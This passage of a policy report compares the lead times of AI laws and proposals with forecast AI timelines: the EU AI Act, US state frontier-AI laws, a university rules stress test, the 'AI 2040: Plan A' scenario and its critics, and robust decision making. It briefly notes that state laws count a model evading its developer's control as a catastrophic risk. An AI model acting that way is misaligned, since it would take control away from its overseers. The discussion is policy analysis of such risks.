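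L is already zero for these duties, so under the formula they are on time however fast AI develops. That meets the easiest standard for a stress test, but the fuller standard also requires the means to act, and there is only a short track record to judge that by. The European Commission treats technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This may work well with cooperative companies, but the formula leaves out the time the talks take.

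### How long recent laws have taken

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. American states have moved faster with narrower laws.

| Law | Became law | First duties | Last main duties | Months from becoming law to last duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | February 2025 | August 2028 | 48 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 3 |
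| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | 18 |

The AI Act will have taken more than seven years from its proposal until its last duties take effect. The states moved faster, but their task was easier. The AI Act regulates thousands of products and uses in 27 countries, whereas the state laws apply only to the few companies that train frontier models. These laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which needs no technical standard and few inspectors. They still address dangerous capabilities directly. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk to include a model that helps build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

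California's SB 53 was the fastest. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025. The Senate accepted them eight days later, and the governor signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But lawmakers had already debated the subject in 2024, when they passed SB 1047, and could draw on hearings and an expert report that the governor had commissioned. Counting from September 2025 therefore leaves out most of the time they spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

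Illinois went further than the other two states. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to retain an auditor annually from 1 January 2028. Counting from December 2026, L is 13 months, and with T at 25 the audit duty tolerates a k of about 1.9. But the text doesn't appear to require the first audit early in the year. If a developer's first audit report arrives in December 2028, L is 24 and the tolerance is close to 1. The state agency's first report recommending changes to the law is due by 1 January 2029, the same month that AI overtakes experts in the illustration.

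The EU can also legislate quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the Council of the EU's press statement *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final vote on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal. The EU was under pressure to finish before 2 August, when most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would otherwise have started. It is also easier to agree on more time for everyone than on new obligations, so eight months is probably a poor guide to how fast the EU could pass a demanding new law.

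### What speed costs

A president or a government department can act in days or weeks, while a legislature needs months. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order binds the agencies at once, but it can't repeal a state law, and the challenges take time. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

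An executive measure works best when it uses powers that a legislature has already granted. The Commission can demand information about a model or have it withdrawn without a new law, because the AI Act provides for both. Where no such power exists, an order rests on one office-holder's authority and has had no public debate, and a successor can revoke it as quickly as it was issued. Companies that expect this to happen have little reason to invest in complying.

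Laws passed in a hurry can need correcting before they take effect. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she warned that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The revision did little harm because nobody had to comply before January 2027. Without the year between signature and effect, the state would have had to enforce the version its own governor thought too vague.

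Postponing a rule late can also cost companies money. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, another law firm's analysis, says the EU published its postponement "at the very last minute", on 24 July, nine days before the original date. Companies that had prepared on time for the August duties had spent money earlier than they needed to, which left them worse off than those that had gambled on a delay. If that happens often, fewer companies will prepare for the next deadline, and the real lead time of every later rule will grow.

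Consultation is slow for a good reason. One European expert, in the survey described below, said democratic decisions take time because all groups in society need to be consulted. Another noted that many people thought the AI Act was rushed and too early, even though it took years to draft. The Centre for Future Generations also worries that the EU's early rules could lock its institutions into an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. The margin doesn't measure a rule's quality, so a badly designed rule that takes effect ten months early scores better than a good one that is a month late.

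### Does law always lag behind?

In a survey of European specialists in AI policy, 81 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, resulting in regulatory gaps. The rest were neutral. The survey, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), was a Policy Delphi, which uses several rounds of questions to bring out disagreements. These figures come from the first round, which ran from 16 April to 7 May 2024 and drew answers from 22 of the 203 people invited.

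The result is striking but rests on 18 people. Only two of the 22 respondents worked in industry, and all 22 answered before the AI Act entered into force. Their expectation of gaps was also a general one, so some rules could still arrive in time. One respondent objected that it is "not universally true" that regulation lags behind innovation, because laws like the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, aren't tied to a particular technology and set expectations that new products must meet.

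The objection is right about the dates. If AI that outperforms experts arrives in January 2029, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 will each have been in force for about three years. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that EU legislators applied the general-purpose duties a year before most of the Act because the technology was moving so fast.

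Being early doesn't guarantee that a law works. The GDPR had applied for years before ChatGPT existed, yet some of the panel considered ChatGPT hardly compatible with it, and Ojanen and colleagues describe the authorities' response as inaction. If that is right, the law came in time but wasn't enforced. In the second round, 84 per cent of the panel rated resources for enforcement as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, more than for any other factor listed. For the feature the objector relied on, a definition of AI that isn't tied to a technology, the figure was 61 per cent.

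Updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts came next, at 78 per cent. These let the Commission fill in or change details without a new law, under powers the legislators have granted it. This is quicker than the full legislative procedure but still takes time. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027, a year after the Omnibus entered into force, to adopt delegated acts that remove overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law, and the Commission must consult national experts first. The Omnibus also removed some of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, on the grounds that uniform rules weren't strictly necessary in those areas.

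Broad duties can save more time. All three state laws require large developers to publish a plan for identifying dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks, and New York and Illinois require them to review it at least once a year. When a new danger appears, a developer can change its plan the same week without waiting for legislators to amend a statute. New York and Illinois then give it thirty days to publish the change with a justification. But the company largely sets the standard by which the state judges it. Four-fifths of the European panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, although only one industry representative took part in that round. The Illinois audits are only a partial remedy, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, but not whether the plan is strict enough.

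Review clauses require officials to revisit a law at set intervals. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from January 2027, and the New York office must do the same from January 2028. This shortens the time it takes to notice that a law needs changing, but the legislature still has to pass the amendments. EU legislators cited the AI Act's clause on reviewing its list of banned practices when they used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. That is fast for the EU, but legislators introduced the ban because such systems were already in wide use, so it came too late for the people whose images had been generated by then.

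Legislators could go further and pass the response in advance, to take effect when a trigger is met. Once a capability arrived, the only remaining steps would be to notice it and enforce the response. The policy would then depend heavily on the tests used to detect the capability. With the weak tests in Bova and colleagues' example, the response would have a 41 per cent chance of never being triggered.

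## How is a policy tested on paper?

A rule can take effect years before the AI it governs arrives and still be impossible to use. An analyst can look for this failure on paper, without workshops or role-play. If the rules already exist, the analyst can check them against scenarios of increasingly capable AI, as Poudyal did for the rules of five universities in Western Australia. If the policy is only a proposal, the analyst can write a detailed story of the future that includes the policy and work out what happens.

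### Five universities and 75 cases

Poudyal began by freezing a set of 133 public documents on 20 July 2026. The number per university ranged from 17 at Edith Cowan University to 38 at Curtin University. The documents included AI policies and rules on exams, privacy, appeals, research ethics and purchasing, because an unusual case may involve several of these at once. Binding rules outranked guidance. Poudyal froze the scenarios and the scoring rules on the same day, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

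The 15 scenarios cover five activities at three levels. At the first level, AI assists a person who stays in control. At the second, the person delegates a limited task to the AI and reviews the output. At the third, which Poudyal calls autonomous substitution, the AI has standing authority or acts across several settings with little review at the time. Because the activity stays recognisable while the AI's role grows, the design is closer to a strict test than most published exercises. Testing each university once against each scenario gives 75 cases.

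The table shows how many of the five universities had a complete route to a decision. The figure for assisted drafting can be calculated from the study's totals.

| Activity | Assistance | Delegation | Autonomous substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed work | AI helps with drafting: 2 | AI produces the assignment: 4 | AI completes a semester's work: 0 |
| Representing a student | Private help with lectures: 0 | AI openly attends in the student's place: 0 | AI represents the student in an appeal: 0 |
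| Group work | AI assists the group: 4 | AI takes on delegated work: 0 | AI collaborates on its own: 0 |
| Research | AI summarises the literature: 5 | AI generates synthetic evidence: 0 | AI conducts the research: 0 |
| Memory of a student | Within one course: 5 | A profile across courses: 0 | A standing agent across university systems: 0 |
| Total | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

To decide whether a route was complete, Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six links:

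- recognition: do the documents recognise this kind of AI, what it does and where?
- authority: do they name someone to decide, with criteria for the decision?
- coherence: are the rules compatible with each other?
- procedure: can the person affected tell what to do next?
- safeguards: do the documents protect against the main risks of the case?
- adaptation: can the university notice a change and revise its rules?

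Poudyal used fixed rules to turn the scores into outcomes rather than adding them up, because excellent principles don't help a student if nobody has the power to decide. A case is resolved if the documents prescribe an answer and score 3 on recognition, authority, procedure and safeguards, and at least 2 on coherence. It is resolved through structured discretion if the documents leave the answer to a named authority, score at least 2 on authority and procedure, and provide a review or appeal.

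A case is indeterminate if recognition, procedure or a critical safeguard scores 0, or if authority scores 0 or 1. A case that avoids these scores but still doesn't qualify as resolved is a near miss, which also counts as indeterminate. The study had a separate category for documents that flatly contradict each other, but no case fell into it.

For example, when an AI system's memory of a student covers a single course, all five universities pass through structured discretion, because a named authority can decide and the student can follow a procedure and ask for a review. At the third level, the system is a standing agent that works across the university. A privacy policy may cover its data and a security standard its passwords, but the documents don't combine these into responsibility for the whole agent. Somebody is nominally in charge, so authority scores 1 rather than 0, but a 1 still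 makes the case indeterminate whatever the other five scores are. Every university scored 1 on authority here, as in all the other cases of autonomous substitution.

### How much the breakpoints show

Of the 75 cases, 6 were resolved, 14 were resolved through structured discretion and 55 were indeterminate. In 50 of those 55, the documents named a role but gave it too few criteria or too little process to decide the case. Missing safeguards (19 cases), unrecognised activities (15) and procedural dead ends (13) occurred only alongside this authority problem. The other five indeterminate cases were near misses.

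This makes the problem fairly easy to fix. Poudyal recommends giving the existing roles criteria, a procedure and a route for review, which may take only a few linking clauses and a standard form. The universities don't need more principles or many new officials. After making the changes, a university can repeat the test to see whether its breakpoint has moved.

It also makes the result fragile, because all 50 failures depend on where one person drew the line between a 1 and a 2 on authority. Poudyal wrote the scenarios, scored all the cases and audited the scores, and acknowledges that the study needs other coders. A more lenient coder might have passed some of the 30 cases that failed only on authority.

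For assessed work, four universities had a complete route for AI that produces the whole assignment, but only two had one for AI that helps with drafting. It is probably easier to write a clear rule about handing in a machine's work than to say how much help is too much. Poudyal records the first failure in each activity as the breakpoint, but in assessed work at least one university failed at assistance and passed at delegation. A breakpoint is therefore a good place to start repairs, but it does not prove that everything beyond it fails.

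The study covers only what universities publish. An internal procedure or a sensible dean might settle a case that seems impossible to resolve from the public documents, and staff may ignore an excellent written procedure. Comparing the scores with how universities handle real cases would show whether the documents predict what happens in practice, which Poudyal calls the crucial question for further research.

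For a schedule stress test, the main gap is that the levels have no dates. The study shows that the rules fail when AI moves from assistance to delegation, but not whether that will happen before the university can change them. An analyst would have to estimate when the shift will happen and how long a rule change will take. If students start sending AI agents to lectures in six months and the university needs twelve to agree a rule, the margin is minus six months. The adaptation score comes closest to measuring the ability to keep up, but it didn't affect the outcome of any case. No case scored the full 3, which requires regular reviews, extra reviews when something changes, and someone responsible for them.

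The levels also mix what AI can do with what people allow it to do. A university can postpone the standing agent by not installing one, and use the time to write the rules. It cannot postpone a student's use of AI at home to complete a semester's work, so it needs that rule sooner.

### Writing a future and putting the policy in it

Proposals often have no clauses to score, so the AI Futures Project tests them with stories. In October 2025 the group called this "scenario scrutiny" and challenged others to try it. The proposer writes a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what would happen next. The proposer also checks whether any government or company in the story has overlooked a move that would serve its interests. If one has, the proposer must explain why in the story or revise it to include the move.

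If nobody can write such a story for a policy, the policy has a serious problem, but a plausible story doesn't prove that a policy is good. The group compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client won't award the contract on the blueprint alone, but the blueprint makes it easier to spot a design that can't be built.

The group lists six kinds of weakness that a story can expose.

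| Weakness | Example | What the story brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to good values | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | The proposer may have no idea how it would work |
| Bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined goal | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with the lead |
| Optimistic assumption | An international safety agreement | Its members have reasons to look for a way out |
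| Inconsistency | A pause agreed by the United States and China | Neither side can check on the other |
| Missing the main problem | Legal liability for AI developers | The race between developers continues |

The group uses the liability law discussed earlier as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. In the group's 2027 scenario, the law doesn't settle the race, though it may have stopped some risky products before then. Liability works by making companies expect to pay for damage, and that expectation is weak if the decisive events are over before a court could hear a case.

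Supporters can object that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. The group accepts this, but suggests that supporters write a story in which the law makes a difference, then ask how likely the story is and how much they had to contort events to get there. This is a fairer test of a modest policy than asking whether it solves the whole problem.

The pause is the more useful example for schedules. While drafting its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to stop AI development before either had a system that could outperform the best programmers. It then noticed that a reliable agreement would need technology to verify what happens inside the other side's data centres, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So the group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

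The change amounts to a lead-time calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the new scenario, estimates that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. If a president who takes office in January 2029 starts from nothing, it would be ready between January 2030 and January 2031. If the pause has to begin in early 2030, preparation that takes longer than the one-year best case must start under the previous president.

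### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its finished scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

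The American presidential candidates of 2028 argue about five options. Plan D is to race at full speed. Under Plan C the United States gives up a few months of its lead for the sake of safety, and under Plan B it also slows China down by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S shuts AI development down. The winner chooses Plan A, a deal with China that runs roughly as follows:

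1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies must publish their AI research.
3. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, with most of the improvement coming from more computing power.
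4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI on a par with the best human experts and use it to work out how to make more advanced systems safe.
5. Around 2040, once they trust the AI systems, they allow superintelligence.

In the story, the authors deliberately have the American government make good choices, while China and everyone else follow their own interests, even when these lead them to undermine the plan. This lets the authors test whether the plan would work with Washington's support, but not how likely that support is.

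A deal like this can fail by being too slow as well as by starting too late. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse, and the group calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips could reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until dangerous AI could run on equipment too small to find. The group therefore rejected a fifty-year pause.

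The more immediate problem is when the plan starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare, an American legal publication, that 2030 was rather late by his own estimate, although it was Larsen's median. In the forecast quoted earlier, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every task before the present presidential term ends in January 2029 at 28 per cent. If that happens, the plan's negotiations would begin after the AI they are meant to slow down has arrived.

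Kokotajlo also regrets that little of importance happens in the scenario before the deal with China, apart from minor reforms such as a transparency law in 2027. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. It would also give the plan something to fall back on if AI arrived early.

### What happens if the deal breaks?

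The most detailed test of the plan came from a sympathetic critic, Tom Davidson of Forethought. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the deal holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow, and that this buildup would make takeoff much faster if the deal ever collapsed. By his reading, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

How much faster the takeoff would be depends on how much AI research benefits from extra computing power. Davidson uses the group's estimate that ten times the computing power makes the takeoff five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave a figure of about three times in the Lawfare interview. The table applies both figures to a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal.

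| Deal breaks in | Computing power | Takeoff lasts, at five times per tenfold increase | Takeoff lasts, at three times per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one country cheats, the other destroys the cheater's new data centres, and the cheater can retaliate in the same way. Kokotajlo reasons that both would then have roughly the computing power they had when the deal began.

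Whether this works again depends on lead time. If a country took five days to detect cheating, decide what to do and destroy the data centres, then on the faster estimate it would have ten days to spare in 2033 but would be more than four days late in 2040. On the slower estimate, it would still be half a day late in 2040. The safeguard weakens the longer the deal holds, because computing power grows with every year of compliance.

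Davidson's main doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first. Here the threat has no value unless it is carried out, but doing so would destroy the country's own data centres too. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. A government that hesitated for a few days could lose everything it was trying to protect.

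Davidson would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could build more data centres later, whereas under Plan A they would have to demolish valuable ones. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI that improves through better algorithms may be harder to monitor. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he makes a good case for trying the reversible one first.

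### The politics the story leaves out

Other critics focused on institutions. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn points out that the plan describes in detail how the United States and China would watch and threaten each other, but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement. In the plan's story, for example, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents shout at each other on the phone until China agrees to a ban. 1a3orn doubts that either country would give the other so much power over its economy without first agreeing on better procedures for resolving disputes.

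One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought even a loose deal would improve on the present, and would welcome a better design. The author also conceded that the argument for China's interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up with the United States. 1a3orn also worried that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, because it would run in data centres that governments monitor. The author answered that the plan would still work if far more of this use were private.

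In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. In the story, an alarmed president reorganises a private industry and commits the country for a decade. In reality, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' objections, and the Senate must approve any treaty. Friedman notes that the plan goes from immature prototypes to worldwide verification in about three years, although the group's own assessment lists core parts of that work as not started or behind schedule. Funding, litigation, treaty approval and technical development are all part of a policy's lead time, and the story skips most of them.

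Friedman reports that the authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Given these odds, the breakdown Davidson describes deserves as much attention as the success.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the plan is too risky and would prefer a shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks the plan deserves serious work, but accepts that it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Whether Plan A is a good policy therefore depends on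 how fast AI develops, since the plan would come too late in the fastest scenarios and be a large mistake in slow ones.

### Too good a story

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the scenario format itself. He argues that a scenario fixes its assumptions at the outset, mixes prediction with advice, and seems more coherent than it is because of its detail. He also says it isn't hard to design one that favours a particular outcome.

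The group disagrees in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, reporting that ideas that had seemed good often conflicted with other parts of the plan, so the authors had to choose between them. That is believable, and the missing verification technology is a good example. But consistency is a weaker standard than realism. The authors could fix the schedule by starting a research programme earlier in the story, whereas a real government would also have had to fund it.

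The group concedes that it would have liked to separate prediction from advice more clearly. It wrote a supplement to distinguish its assumptions from its hopes, but considers the problem inherent in the format. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, found it hard to tell which parts of Plan A were goals and which were there for realism. He also suggested removing the dates because readers fixate on them. But a schedule stress test needs dates to show whether anything is late.

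The group had warned of several of these problems in its 2025 essay. A story follows one path, and a phrase like "with 38 per cent probability" doesn't fit into it, so the group puts the uncertainty into footnotes and supplements. Writing so much detail can also make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks this problem is worse with abstract arguments, and it relies on outside reviewers to find the gaps. The reviewers of Plan A did find some, although Davidson had already raised his main objection when he read a draft.

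The group aims to write many scenarios with different starting points to avoid fixating on one future, and it deliberately moved the default date from 2027 in its first scenario to 2030 in its second. *AI 2040* also has branches in which China cheats or regulators approve unsafe systems. But the first scenario was a forecast, so the group has not yet shown how Plan A would fare on the 2027 schedule, which is the most important comparison for a schedule stress test.

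### What each method can detect

The university study and *AI 2040* failed to detect almost opposite things.

| Problem with a policy | Reading the rules | Writing a story |
|---|---|---|
| An official has no criteria or procedure for deciding | Detects it reliably | Easy to miss, because the author can make the official decide |
| Something the policy depends on doesn't exist yet | Detects it only if the rules mention it | Detects it if the author works through each step |
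| A rival has reason to cheat | Doesn't detect it | Detects it if the author takes the rival's side seriously |
| Staff ignore the rules or improvise | Doesn't detect it | The author has to guess |
| The policy comes too late | Only if the analyst adds dates | Only for the dates in the story |

Scores based on reading the rules are also easier to check than stories, because another researcher can score the same 133 documents and see exactly where the results differ. Two people who write stories about the same policy will probably describe different futures, and it may be impossible to tell whether the policy or the plot caused the difference. The group's own tabletop exercise partly addresses this by giving each role to a different person, so no single author decides how everybody reacts.

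The methods work better together. 1a3orn objects to the same failure in Plan A that Poudyal found in 50 university cases. In the dispute over AI that keeps learning, it is clear that the two presidents decide, but they have no criteria or procedure. Under Poudyal's rules, the case would score 1 on authority and be indeterminate. The story was still useful, because nobody might have thought of the dispute without it. A government drafting such a deal could use a story to list the decisions it will have to make, then check whether the text specifies who makes each one, on what grounds and within how many days.

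## Which policies hold up in both slow and fast futures?

Whether Plan A is a good policy depends on how fast AI develops. A government can't know that in advance, but it can look for a policy that does tolerably well whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

The best-known method for this is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND have applied to problems such as water supply and flood protection. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails:

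1. Officials and other interested people agree on their goals, the policies to consider and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on a different set of assumptions.
3. They work out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. They weigh up possible remedies, and repeat the process until the officials settle on a policy.

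For example, a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency then considered checking supply against demand every five years and acting if the gap passed a set threshold. This alone cut the failures to about 30. More recycling and more storage of surplus water cut them to 25.

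Most of the improvement came from monitoring, which is encouraging for AI policies that rely on triggers. But water shortages build up over years, while AI can improve a great deal within months, so a check every five years would be too infrequent for AI.

In another case, the US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed the conclusion. AI scenarios that leave out the government's response, as the British ones do, could mislead in the same way.

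AI policy is also harder to model than water policy. Nobody has a reliable formula for how a licensing law changes the chance of an AI disaster, so analysts tend to use a handful of scenarios and expert judgement instead of thousands of computer runs.

### Choosing by regret

One way to compare the results is by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss there minus the smallest loss that any of the available policies would have achieved:

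regret = loss under this policy − lowest achievable loss in the same future

The analyst finds each policy's largest regret across all the futures, then chooses the policy for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose a government is considering three policies. It could require companies to get a strict licence for every frontier model from now on, wait until AI causes serious harm before acting, or build testing capacity now and restrict models only when tests reveal certain dangerous abilities (the triggers). The table gives invented losses from 0 to 100, covering both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy, with the regret in brackets.

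| Policy | Fast arrival | Middle | Slow arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | 20 (0) | 25 (5) | 40 (35) | 35 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 40 (20) | 5 (0) | 80 |
| Testing capacity with triggers | 35 (15) | 20 (0) | 15 (10) | 15 |

Building testing capacity holds up best across slow and fast futures. It is the best policy only in the middle case, but it does almost as well as licensing if AI arrives fast and almost as well as waiting if AI arrives slowly.

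Now suppose the tests find the danger, but officials take months to agree on what it means and to impose the triggered restrictions. If this delay raises the loss in the fast case from 35 to 70, the trigger policy's largest regret becomes 50 (70 − 20), and licensing is the better choice because its largest regret is 35. If each month of delay adds five points to the loss, a seven-month delay would cause this increase, and licensing is better whenever the delay exceeds four months.

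In a faster future, officials have less time to carry out a policy, even if its goals and legal powers stay the same. A policy is therefore robust only if officials can carry it out in time in the fastest future considered. Analysts who ignore how long that takes will probably overrate the policy.

Comparing policies by regret doesn't require anyone to agree on how likely each future is, but ignoring likelihood can also lead to odd choices. Even with the slow triggers, testing has a lower average loss than licensing if the chance of fast arrival is below about 23 per cent and the other two futures are equally likely. A government that trusts its forecasts might reasonably choose by average loss instead. Combining all losses into one number also hides what kinds of loss a policy causes. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes robust decision making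 as an analysis of several objectives, so officials can see whether a policy gains safety by sacrificing another goal, such as economic growth.

### Twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has tested policies for Europe against its five scenarios:

- Plateau: progress slows, and models that anyone can download spread widely.
- Big AI: progress continues at its present pace, and a few companies dominate.
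- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for the lead and neglect safety.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate limits.
- Takeoff: AI fully automates AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next.

To construct them, CFG reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest by similarity.

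The team stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, and they are already becoming outdated. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. The nine questions also leave out CFG's most extreme kind of takeoff, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. A policy that passes in all five scenarios could therefore still fail in a faster one.

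For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members independently assessed more than forty policy options. They scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability (how easily politicians could agree on it) and difficulty of implementation. They also noted where it would be especially valuable or do harm, said how confident they were in recommending it, and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to the staff's confidence and top-ten votes. It rated six of them very urgent. The last two columns show CFG's verdict on each in the fastest and slowest scenarios.

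| Very urgent option | Political tractability | Difficulty | In Takeoff | In Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | Low | High | Essential | Valuable, less urgent |
| Hire AI experts at close to industry pay | Medium | High | Essential | Valuable |
| Create zones with fast permits for data centres | Medium | Moderate | Critical | Valuable |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack | High | Moderate | Critical | Valuable |
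| Fund research to make models harder to misuse | Medium | High | Highly valuable | Critical |
| Fund basic AI safety science | High | Low | Essential | Valuable |

The urgency scores don't separate the options very well, because the other fourteen all received the middle rating and none received the lowest. CFG's conclusion also lists simpler digital regulation and a stronger European position in semiconductors among the measures that can't wait, although CFG gave both only the middle rating. CFG calls the scores indicative, which is fair, since all seven evaluators worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios.

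The selection rule is a more serious limitation. An option had to help in several futures, so a measure that would be vital in Takeoff but harmful in Plateau was unlikely to be selected. Strict licensing could be left off the list for this reason, even if it were the only measure that worked in time. The list is therefore a good guide to what Europe could do without knowing which future to expect, but not to what it would need in the fastest one.

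### Could Europe finish them before a takeoff?

CFG says that Europe couldn't build the capacity it needs during a takeoff and that this capacity "must already be in place". Lead times are therefore crucial, and CFG gives several but doesn't compare them with a date. The table compares them with a takeoff in January 2029, the date assumed earlier for the AI Act, which is 25 months after December 2026.

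| Task | Lead time | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance for an expert from industry | 6–18 months | +19 to +7 |
| A scientific AI programme with other countries | 1–3 years | +13 to −11 |
| Permits for a data centre | More than 4 years | Worse than −23 |
| Tripling the EU's data-centre capacity | 5–7 years | −35 to −59 |
| Permits and grid connection for a power plant | 5–9 years | −35 to −83 |

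Capital-markets reform would probably be late too. It would let European AI companies raise money more easily across borders, but it requires EU countries to harmonise their insolvency laws, financial supervision and market rules. CFG rates the politics as difficult. If the reform took as long as the AI Act, which took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, it would be 15 months late. Investors would then still need time to find companies to fund, and the companies would need time to build something. CFG calls the reform essential in Takeoff "for rapid mobilization when needed", but it can help with that only if Europe has finished it by then.

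The proposed "CERN for AI" has the same problem. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, run jointly by its member countries. In the AI version, EU countries and partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan would work together to develop trustworthy AI, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. CFG considers it highly valuable in Takeoff, because its researchers could pursue approaches to safety that companies neglect. But governments would first have to agree on how to fund and control it, then recruit staff and obtain computers. If it needed a new data centre and the permits took four years, construction couldn't begin before December 2030.

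The fast-permit zones are meant to solve this. They would use sites such as former coal power plants, which already have strong grid connections. CFG expects approvals there to take months instead of years. But the EU would first have to pass a law. Even if the law took only a year and the permits another six months, builders would have seven months left before January 2029.

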